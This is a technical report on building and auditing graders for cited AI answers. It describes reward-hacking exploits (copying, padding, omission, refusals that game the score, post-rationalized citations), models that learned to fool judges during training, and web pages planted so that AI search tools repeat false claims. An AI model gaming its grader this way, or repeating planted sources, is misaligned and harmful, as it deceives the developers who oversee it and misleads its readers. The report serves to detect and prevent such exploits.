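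Their 8-billion-parameter model refused more often, and its rate of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. To test whether it had lost knowledge, they asked the questions again and told it to make its best guess. Its accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had learned to withhold answers, many of them wrong, that it would still give when told to guess.

Refusals can also improve a score without changing what the model gets right. Amatya and colleagues tested FLAME, a method that trains a model to prefer its more precise answers, on 1,000 short factual questions.

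| Model | Questions attempted | Correct answers | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 188 | 34 | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 149 | 32 | 21.5% | 3.2% |

FLAME looks better if the score excludes refusals and very slightly worse if it includes them. The score without refusals helps someone decide how far to trust an answer, but it has to be reported with the refusal rate. The refusal rate is itself hard to judge without knowing whether the question had an answer. For the untrained models in Pham and colleagues' study, Gemma classified 85% of refusals as cases where the passages lacked the answer, so a model that never refused would not have been better.

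### Measurements that reveal each exploit

| Exploit | Why the score rises | Measurements that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copied sentences are nearly always supported | Copy share; share of answers with no authored sentence |
| Padding | Empty, obvious, repeated or off-topic sentences pass easily | Vacuous share; change in the score after removing such sentences |
| Omission | Fewer difficult claims means fewer failures | Relevant supported claims per answer; coverage of a reference answer |
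| Refusal | A refusal passes the check or drops out of the score | Refusal rate on questions the sources can answer; accuracy on all questions |

These measurements are most useful as comparisons with the same model before training. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B already had a copy share of 39% on ASQA, so a share of 73% after training is a sign of an exploit, but 39% is not. Pham and colleagues flagged a trained model if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate rose by more than three percentage points, or if its answers fell below 85% of their original length. This rule flagged at least one exploit in 55 of the 60 results from the three methods they compared with ASC, and none in ASC's 20 results. The exact cutoffs are arbitrary, but ASC was still not flagged when the researchers varied the three-point margin from 1 to 10.

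A grader needs all four kinds of measurement because one exploit can hide another. If a model replaces half of its specific claims with background facts, the answer's length and number of supported claims may both stay the same. Only a relevance filter or a comparison with a reference answer would then show that the answer has become less useful to the reader. Reference answers are expensive to write, but a few hundred are enough to check a trained model, even if that is too few to train on.

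## What a supported citation does not establish

An answer can mislead even if every source it cites exists and supports the claim it is cited for. A source can be wrong, and the answer may leave out others that disagree. The model may also have chosen its citations after reaching an answer, or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow from the supported claims.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) classifies attacks by whether they change the claim, the evidence or both, and by whether they mislead the search for evidence or the final verdict. An attacker can reword a claim until a checker accepts it, or tamper with the evidence by publishing a false page for a search tool to find. A checker cannot stop the second attack by comparing claims with sources more accurately.

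### False, planted and machine-written sources

ProPublica reporters found a website for a Texas company, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, that claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage. The company exists on paper, but everything on the site appears to be fictional. Its phone numbers were dead, and its code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, still presented the business as real and said it had recently won an industry award. A support checker would have passed the statement about the award because the website said the same thing.

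Nobody knows why someone built that site, but other people publish pages in order to be cited. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, wrote a post on his own website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reports that Claude did not repeat it as fact, and that companies use the same trick to put their own products at the top of "best of" lists.

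Planting a page does not always work. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but that the researchers' other planted topics mostly failed. A Business Insider reporter who tried to take Germain's hot dog title also failed. Planted pages probably do best on subjects that few other pages cover. Google gave a similar explanation for the Brownsville error, saying that there may be little good information on uncommon search terms.

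Academic sources can also contain fabricated claims. In 2024 a Swedish team invented a skin disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Futurism reports that within weeks Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. Three researchers then cited the fake preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. A grader that accepts peer-reviewed journals as sources would have accepted that paper until the journal retracted it.

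Machine-written sources are common. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-generated text. It flagged about 16% of the pages it could read. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among those cited, the overall figure would be about 23%.

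Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much higher rate for ChatGPT, at 42.7% of references in June 2026. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, which attract marketing pages. They also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to.

A machine-written page can be accurate. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that answer accuracy stayed stable even though synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool and over 80% of what the search returned. The greater danger is circular sourcing, where a model cites pages that came from its own earlier answers.

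Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, simulated a model answering questions from web pages that were gradually replaced by its own articles. The model answered each question ten times from real pages. They then had it expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with that article, and repeated the process. For comparison questions, they called the answers *collapsed* when all ten named the same items. A single replacement raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 23%. In a more realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, 74% to 83% of questions ended in collapse, depending on the model and type of question. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pool would predict, even after a control for quality. No new human writing entered the simulations, so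 they probably exaggerate how fast this would happen on the web. But in a collapsed set of answers, every claim can have a supporting citation even though the cited pages only repeat what the model wrote before.

To catch such sources, a grader needs to check source quality separately. It can check who published the page, whether the publisher gains from the claim, and whether a journal has retracted the paper. It can also trace pages to their origin and count those that repeat one source as a single source. Yu, Kim and Kim found that search rankers based on language models kept out harmful pages better than a standard keyword method, which let through about 19%. Rejecting every page that looks machine-written is a poor substitute, because it would exclude accurate pages and still accept a hoax that a person like Germain wrote by hand.

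### Leaving out the sources that disagree

Suppose three good studies measured night-time accidents in towns that switched to LED lamps. The smallest found a 12% fall, and the two larger ones found no change. A model writes that "a study of relit towns found a 12% fall in night-time accidents" and cites the small study. The citation is correct and the source is sound, but the sentence misleads readers about the overall evidence because it omits the two larger studies.

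Support scores do not penalize an answer for citing one study that supports its claim and omitting larger studies that disagree. A grader that keeps the best score from any passage counts the claim as supported if one study supports it, however many others disagree. Mentioning the larger studies can lower the score. An answer with four supported sentences scores 100%. Adding a fifth, accurate sentence that the checker has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting lowers the expected score to 98%.

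Few studies seem to have directly measured how often AI answers omit contrary evidence. The nearest evidence comes from Druck and Smith's simulations. When they asked for the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers but had dropped out by the tenth round. This example involves a missing game rather than a missing study, but it shows that answers can narrow a lot without any loss of citations.

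The best remedy is for the grader to look for evidence the answer does not cite. It can search for the opposite of each main claim and run the support checker on what it finds. It should write its own queries, since the model that wrote the answer may have searched only for "LED lamps reduce accidents" and never retrieved the larger studies. It also needs to run the quality check on the pages it finds, or one bad page could make a settled question look disputed. For a fixed set of test questions, an expert can instead list the important findings on each side in advance and check whether the answer mentions them.

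### Citations chosen after the answer

A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory, then look through the retrieved pages for one that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They distinguish a *correct* citation, whose source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if

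1. a is among the documents the model retrieved,
2. a supports s, and
3. a had a causal effect on s.

If the page says that Berlin is the capital, the faithful and post-rationalized answers look identical. Either serves a reader who only wants to confirm the fact. The difference matters when the reader takes the citation as a sign that the model based its answer on the page. A model that picks pages because they match its memory will also find support for outdated answers if an outdated page is available.

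No one can detect post-rationalization by reading the answer and its source. The tester has to change what the model reads and run the model again.

**Altering a source.** To test sentence A, someone could change 4,200 lamps to 3,700 throughout the council's report and repeat the question. A model that now answers 3,700 was using the report, and one that still answers 4,200 was relying on memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this test for dates and other numbers in answers from six open models. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, even though the cited passage could no longer contain the value.

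These rates depend on the edit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model resists an implausible source, which is often desirable. The largest Qwen model gave both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. In an earlier version of the test, the rates were roughly twice as high because the model could still read the true value in page titles.

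Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from an answer into a document that the model had not cited for them, then ran the model again. Command R+, a model built to cite sources, cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. Both figures exclude cases where the copied statement did not reappear in the new answer.

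Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller Qwen model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. They subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same document without the added words. The remaining rate was 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

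The raw count needs to be compared with a control. For documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited the altered document 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited the document every time without the added words.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. The added words are in the document, so the model may just be following its instruction to cite the passages. A citation that moves to the cartoon also does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the Ledger article and then matched its sentence to the wrong passage.

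If an answer stays the same after its cited source is removed, that is only weak evidence that the source didn't matter, because another page may contain the same fact. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, removing one passage at a time separated memory from reading with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which the citations matched the expected sources perfectly. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

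Abbas and colleagues also tried entailment models, which did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. They attribute this to the problem itself, since a post-rationalized citation does support its claim. That argument holds for ordinary text, but their test used the edited passages, where an answer from memory contradicts its source. A good support checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result reflects the entailment models they used more than the nature of the problem.

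The best detector tested compares how likely the model is to produce a value with and without the passages. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but at least 55% of its flags were wrong at every setting. It mostly detects whether the model already knows the value. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases.

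For now, the practical remedy is to run the altering test on a sample of questions and report the rate for the whole system. Developers who control the model can also try to change how it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identified internal components that influence citations and corrected some citation failures by intervening on them. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a training penalty for citations that follow added words, but they have not trained a model with it. The penalty would have to be combined with a reward for support, because a model could avoid it by always citing the first passage. Rewarding correct answers is not enough, since three search agents trained that way post-rationalized about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more on the web-based questions.

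### Supported claims that do not connect

An answer can also contain several well-cited facts with no link between them. One invented example is the question "Which bridge, opened in 1931, was designed by an engineer born in the town that replaced 4,200 street lamps in 2019?" A model answers "Holm Bridge" and names Wexcombe as the town and Ada Marsh as the engineer.

| Requirement | Do the cited pages support it? |
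|---|---|
| Wexcombe replaced 4,200 lamps in 2019 | yes |
| Marsh was born in Wexcombe | yes |
| Marsh designed Holm Bridge | no |
| Holm Bridge opened in 1931 | yes |

Three of the four requirements have support, but nothing ties the bridge to Marsh or the town, so any bridge from 1931 would have scored just as well.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward that catches this, which they call *citation-aware rubric rewards*. Before training, a language model splits each question into requirements like those in the table, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to identify. A judge model then grades each answer in three steps:

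1. It checks whether the answer names everything a requirement refers to.
2. It checks whether the cited pages support the requirement with those names filled in.
3. The software starts from the final answer and follows supported requirements that share a name. Only those it can reach count.

The rubric reward is the fraction of requirements the software reaches. In the example, the software starts at Holm Bridge and reaches the opening date, but it cannot reach Marsh because the requirement connecting her to the bridge has no support. The reward is therefore 1/4. Without the third step, it would be 3/4.

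A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its rubric reward compares with the best in its group. Zhang and colleagues also read at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that an agent cannot gain by citing everything it finds.

A 4-billion-parameter search agent was trained with different versions of the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on four sets of difficult search questions.

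| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Rubrics without the connection step | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Full reward | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Full reward, with rubric points for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Dropping the connection step lowered performance by 2.4 to 6.3 points, about half or more of the rubrics' gain on each set. Zhang and colleagues explain that without this step, agents learned to find names that satisfied individual requirements but had nothing to do with the answer. Giving rubric points to wrong answers worked worse than using no rubrics.

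The problem also appears in agents that never trained on the rubrics. On some of the BrowseComp questions, a larger agent supported an average of 6.2 of 10.1 requirements before reinforcement learning, but only 4.5 of them connected to its answer. After training with the full reward, it supported 6.6, and 5.2 of them connected to its answer.

Because the requirements are fixed in advance, an agent can't raise its score by ignoring a difficult one, which helps a little with selective evidence. But the requirements come from the question, and a question about street lamps will not list the studies that disagree. The method also needs questions with a known short answer and a clear chain of steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to open-ended questions.

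Supported claims can also share a name without justifying the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose sources show that Wexcombe installed LED lamps in 2019 and that its night-time accidents had fallen by 2021. An answer that concludes the lamps caused the fall has connected evidence, since every claim is about Wexcombe, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Accidents may have fallen because there was less traffic. A grader can test the inference by giving the support checker the supported claims as the source and the conclusion as the claim. A strict checker should reject the conclusion.

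### Why a traceable error is easier to correct

A defender of provenance checks can reply that a false claim with a real source is better than a false claim with none, because a reader can trace the error. The Brownsville reporters traced the website to its hosting company, which suspended the site after they asked about it. The bixonimania preprints are gone, and *Cureus* retracted the paper that cited them. If a chatbot had asserted without a source that the disease existed, there would have been no document to withdraw.

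The reply is good, but it holds only if someone opens the source. Germain argues that people rarely click the links in AI answers. Corrections can also spread an error. Germain thinks his hot dog claim beat his rival's partly because the BBC article exposing the hoax had repeated it. Once other pages have copied a claim, taking down the original page leaves the copies in place.

Tracing a citation to its source helps least when an answer cites evidence selectively. A reader who opens the small study of LED lamps will find the 12% fall as the answer described it, but no link to the two larger studies that found no change.

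## Combining the checks and testing the grader

No single check catches every failure, so a grader for cited text has to combine several. A builder can follow this procedure:

1. Have people label a few hundred claim-citation pairs from the systems that the grader will score.
2. Run the cheap deterministic checks on format, length and the existence of each cited source.
3. Run a support checker on the remaining pairs.
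4. Score how much of the question the answer covers and whether its claims are relevant.
5. Combine the results so that an answer cannot make up for weak support with points earned elsewhere.
6. Use the labels to set the support checker's threshold.
7. Once training starts, regrade samples with a *held-out checker* (one that never supplies the training reward), have people audit some of the passes, and watch for signs of reward hacking.

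### Gates, rewards and watched measurements

Each check can have one of three roles. A *gate* sets the score to zero when the check fails. A *scored reward* raises or lowers the score by degrees. A *watched measurement* goes on the developer's dashboard and has no effect on the score.

A gate stops an optimizer from trading one quality for another. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, warns that models will rush out wrong answers to collect points for format. Its reward is therefore 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0 for any wrong answer. *H²R* (2026) tested a similar gate in mathematics training, where a model earned credit for good intermediate steps only if its final answer was right. Accuracy was 45.7% with the gate, 41.3% with a softer version and 39.1% with no gate.

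Gates make a check's mistakes more serious. Suppose an index search wrongly rejects 5% of real references, and an answer scores zero if any reference fails. If the mistakes are independent, 64% of flawless answers with 20 references would score zero. A gate on the whole answer therefore suits only checks that almost never reject good work.

A gate that few answers pass also gives the model little to learn from, because GRPO ignores a group in which every answer scores zero. If 5% of answers pass, about two thirds of groups of eight will have no passing answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, suggests partial credit for a reward stuck at zero, and a correctness gate once a model starts exploiting a reward with several parts.

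For a graded score, multiplying works better than a cutoff. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared ways of discouraging long answers. Multiplying the quality reward by a length term shortened answers without lowering quality. Applying a length term only above a quality threshold gave worse results and made answers too short.

If a measurement is monitored but not rewarded, training doesn't directly push the model to distort it. Google's accidental penalty on its model's reasoning showed how a reward can spoil useful evidence. But picking the training checkpoint with the best copy share also optimizes for copy share, even if it isn't rewarded, so at least one measurement should play no part in such choices.

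| Check | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required parts present, length under a hard limit | Gate | Almost no errors |
| Cited item is in the log of retrieved pages | Gate on that citation | Exact match that an invented source cannot pass |
| Cited work is in an index | Scored per citation | Indexes miss real works |
| Source supports the claim | Scored per claim | Too many errors for a gate on the whole answer |
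| Coverage and relevance | Scored | Without them, short or off-topic answers can win |
| Copy share, vacuous share, refusals, citations per claim, overused phrases | Watched | Penalties on whole answers tend to produce new shortcuts |

Copying and vacuity can also be gates on single sentences, as in Pham and colleagues' ASC.

### From cheap checks to usefulness

The deterministic checks come first because a support checker cannot judge a page that the software failed to fetch. They also keep technical failures separate from unsupported claims, though they may not save much money. In Leung and colleagues' test set, a link check would have removed fewer than 2% of the pairs.

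If the model searches for its sources, the best quick check is to compare each identifier it cites with the log of what its tools returned. The model can't change that log by rewording its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same precaution in a simple grid game. Its grader reads the result from the game itself, because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing the success message.

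A separate reward for topical relevance adds little, since a page that supports a claim is nearly always on its topic. The relevance score still helps diagnose errors. A citation that fails on both relevance and support probably points to the wrong page, while one that fails only on support probably points to the right page but misstates what it says.

The support score needs to be paired with a usefulness score, or the model can raise its score by leaving things out. A common way to measure usefulness is to list the points a good answer should contain and have a judge mark which ones the answer includes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how this method can go wrong. In its rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving out undesirable content. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's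 answer on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The training judge in that run was strong, so a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem. A coverage score should credit only supported claims that help answer the question, and it needs a length limit. A refusal should earn credit only when the sources lack the answer.

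One simple way to combine the two is to multiply coverage by the share of claims with support:

| Answer | Coverage | Support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 60% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Same answer with speculative additions | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| One safe sentence | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |

The product is higher for the careful answer than for either shortcut. But the evidence for multiplying comes from length control, so a builder should try this formula in a small training run before relying on it.

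### What a real reward pays for

Terzolo and colleagues' reward for research reports is a weighted sum:

r = 0.7 rubric + 0.1 citation + 0.1 format + 0.1 search

For the rubric score, an LLM judge rates the report from 0 to 5 on each criterion in a list. The citation score is 0.6 times the average support score of the cited passages, plus 0.4 times the share of cited items that the system actually retrieved. The format score gives 0.5 for a marked answer section, 0.3 for having a citation and 0.2 for having used a tool. The search score is the number of tool calls divided by three, capped at 1.

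| Term | Most it can add | Cheapest way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.70 | Mention every listed point, at length |
| Support for cited passages | 0.06 | Cite only the claims that are easiest to support |
| Cited items were retrieved | 0.04 | Cite anything the search returned |
| Format | 0.10 | One answer section, one citation, one tool call |
| Search | 0.10 | Any three tool calls |

A model can earn 0.24 points by making three searches and citing one of the results, whatever its report says. These points matter little under GRPO once every answer in a group has them. The agents averaged about 3.9 tool calls per report in one training run, so many reports had probably reached the cap on points for searching.

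The support term is too small to offset gains in the rubric term. With ten equally weighted criteria, fully meeting one more adds 0.07, while the entire support term is worth 0.06. A model would therefore gain by adding an unsupported paragraph that satisfies one more criterion, even if every citation in the report then failed. If coverage is used as the rubric score, the speculative answer in the earlier example scores 0.53 on these two terms and the careful one scores 0.47.

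The retrieval test is the best-designed of the small terms because an invented identifier always fails it, but it does not check whether the item supports the claim. Terzolo and colleagues' software has a setting that turns off the support judgment, which makes the full citation score depend on the retrieval test alone. Their length penalty is off by default, so little discourages a model from padding a report to satisfy the rubric.

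*OpenReward* (2025) suggests a better way to reward searching. It trained a model to judge long answers using search tools, and rewarded tool use only when the final judgment was correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of correctness, and too little when only correctness was rewarded. Research reports seldom have one correct answer, so a builder could instead reward a search only if the report cites one of its results for a supported claim.

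Terzolo and colleagues designed this reward to test a training method and did not compare it with other rewards. The table shows which shortcuts would increase the reward, but not how often their models used them.

### Matching the threshold to human labels

Most small support checkers return a score between 0 and 1, and many developers accept a claim if it scores at least 0.5. That cutoff can make the estimated error rate far too high or too low on new text. Godbole and Jia tested a simple correction, choosing the threshold at which the checker flags the same share of claims as people do.

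Suppose people label 300 pairs and find 60 of them, or 20%, unsupported. The builder sorts the pairs by the checker's score and sets the threshold just above the 60th-lowest score, so that the checker also flags 20%. If the 300 pairs are a random sample, the human rate has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

Godbole and Jia set the threshold using labeled claims from one language model, then estimated the error rates of five others. They repeated this with each of the six models as the source of the labeled claims. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated error rates and those based on human labels for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

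| Text | No correction | Threshold matched to human rate | Threshold with best balanced accuracy | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the human rate improved the estimates on all four kinds of text, while choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made them all worse. This is probably because balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight even when unsupported ones are rare. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, a threshold that wrongly rejects another 10% of the supported ones adds 9.5 points to the estimated error rate.

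The last column uses a formula, which also works for checkers that return only a yes or no:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (share of bad claims caught − false rejection rate)

For the earlier checker that flags 19% of claims when 20% are unsupported, the formula gives 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, the correct rate. The formula fails if the labels contain too few bad claims to measure the share caught. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, labels from GPT-3.5, which had an error rate of 0.8%, produced an average gap of 65.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for labels from a Llama model with an error rate of 13.5%. The labels should therefore come from a system that makes plenty of mistakes.

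Matching the rate does not make individual verdicts more accurate. A checker that wrongly passes 30 of the 300 pairs and wrongly rejects another 30 still matches the human rate, because the errors cancel. The matched threshold is best for reporting how often a system makes errors. For a training reward, the builder should look at wrong passes and wrong rejections separately and usually choose a stricter threshold, unless that threshold rejects so many good claims that the model stops making them.

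Godbole and Jia also recommend labeling examples that share different amounts of wording with the source, and some whose evidence lies in distant parts of a long document. If the builder picks extra examples of these kinds, those examples need less weight in the overall rate, or the threshold will be set for an unrealistic mix.

### Why training needs a second grader

Calibration describes how a grader performs on the text that people labeled, but training changes the text being graded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three judges on a separate panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

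In every run, the training score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had already started to fall, so a developer who watched only the training score would have kept training. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The held-out checker should come from a different model family, because related models are more likely to share mistakes. Even then, it and the training judge can fail on the same answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes models that were trained against reasoning judges and learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. People therefore need to read some of the answers.

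A builder can also test the whole monitoring system by planting a flaw in the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this and software that looks for hacking in the training outputs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one set of experiments, models began exploiting six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A trial run of 50 steps would therefore have ended before any exploitation began. An auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs, but a detector that catches only 61% of such runs would still flag all six about 5% of the time.

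### How many passes to audit

An audit of passes estimates how many of the claims the grader accepts are bad. People take a random sample of accepted pairs, read the sources and count the mistakes. If the true share of bad pairs among the passes is x, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − x)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

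| Passes audited | Bad pairs found | Upper bound on the bad share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

These bounds apply to the share of passes that are bad, which can be far lower than the false pass rate. Suppose a grader accepts 9,000 of 10,000 pairs, and an audit of 100 passes finds no mistakes. Up to 3% of the passes, or 270 pairs, could be bad. If 800 of the 1,000 rejected pairs are also bad, the grader may have accepted 270 of 1,070 bad pairs, a false pass rate of about 25%. To estimate that rate, people have to audit rejections as well.

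The calculation assumes that the auditors make no mistakes and that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs from five reports are not independent, because one report often repeats the same error. Taking one pair from each of 100 reports avoids this. The bound also applies only to the checkpoint that people audited, so a long training run needs several audits.

Random sampling finds new exploits slowly, so auditors should also read the highest-scoring answers and the pairs on which checkers disagree. When the six judges that helped label Leung and colleagues' test disagreed about support, each matched the final human label only 43% to 67% of the time, so a majority vote of models is a poor substitute for a person on these pairs. Auditors must leave this targeted sample out when they calculate the bound, because they chose it to contain more mistakes than usual.

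### Warning signs during training

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises while answers get much shorter | The model is leaving out difficult claims | Count relevant supported claims per answer and give coverage more weight |
| Score rises while exact match or the held-out score falls | The model is exploiting the training checker or a gap in the reward | Plot each reward term separately, read the top-scoring answers and return to the last good checkpoint |
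| Copy share rises | Copied sentences pass more often than written ones | Give copied sentences no credit |
| Refusals increase | Refusals pass the checks or drop out of the score | Test questions that the sources can answer and give wrong refusals zero |
| Citations per claim increase | A term pays for each citation, or extra sources give the checker more chances to accept a claim | Cap the sources per claim and give no credit to those that add nothing |
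| Nearly all answers get the same score | Few answers pass a gate, or every answer has earned the easy points | Check each gate's pass rate and remove terms that no longer separate answers |

Each sign is a reason to investigate, but it can have a harmless cause. For example, answers may be shorter only because they have lost padding. Pham and colleagues' three-point and 85% margins are reasonable starting points for an alarm.

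The test set has to be large enough to distinguish the chosen margin from noise. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 examples to 500. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 examples and 2 points with 500, so an alarm with a three-point threshold would mostly pick up noise on the smaller set.

### Cost, delay and upkeep

Support checks use most of the computing in grading. Terzolo and colleagues' research run made an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 judge calls, or roughly one per report. Checking 20 claims in each report with separate calls would have required more than a million. A builder can reduce the number of calls by putting several claims in each one, or by checking a random five of the 20. Any claim might still be checked, so supporting each one raises the model's expected reward. However, if 80% of a report's claims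 have support, an estimate of that share from five claims has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which makes comparisons between answers noisy.

The choice of judge matters even more. Of the eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and the two scored too closely on support to rank. It makes sense to test a cheap judge on local labels first and save the expensive ones for held-out grading. Human audits cost more per item. At five minutes a pair, 100 passes take about eight hours to audit and 300 take 25.

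Slow checks also delay training, because GRPO can't calculate an advantage until it has the scores for the whole group. Terzolo and colleagues stop waiting for the rubric judge after 90 seconds. *QuarkMedSearch* grades finished answers while the model is still writing others. A grader with a time limit should record a timeout separately from a failed claim, or the model will learn to avoid sources that take a long time to read.

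A working grader still needs upkeep. Web pages change, so the grader should save the version it read. Changing the judge can also shift every score. On relevance and support combined, GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of Leung and colleagues' pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%. Anyone who switches judges has to set the threshold again and regrade older results before comparing them with new ones.

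Surface-feature checks are enough on their own when the surface feature is the whole requirement, as with a word limit or a file format. They are also enough for removing broken or repetitive drafts before a person reads the rest, provided nobody uses the same checks to train the model or choose the best draft. A team that can't run support checks on every answer can use surface checks as gates, leave citation counts out of the reward, and have people check a random sample of the citations.
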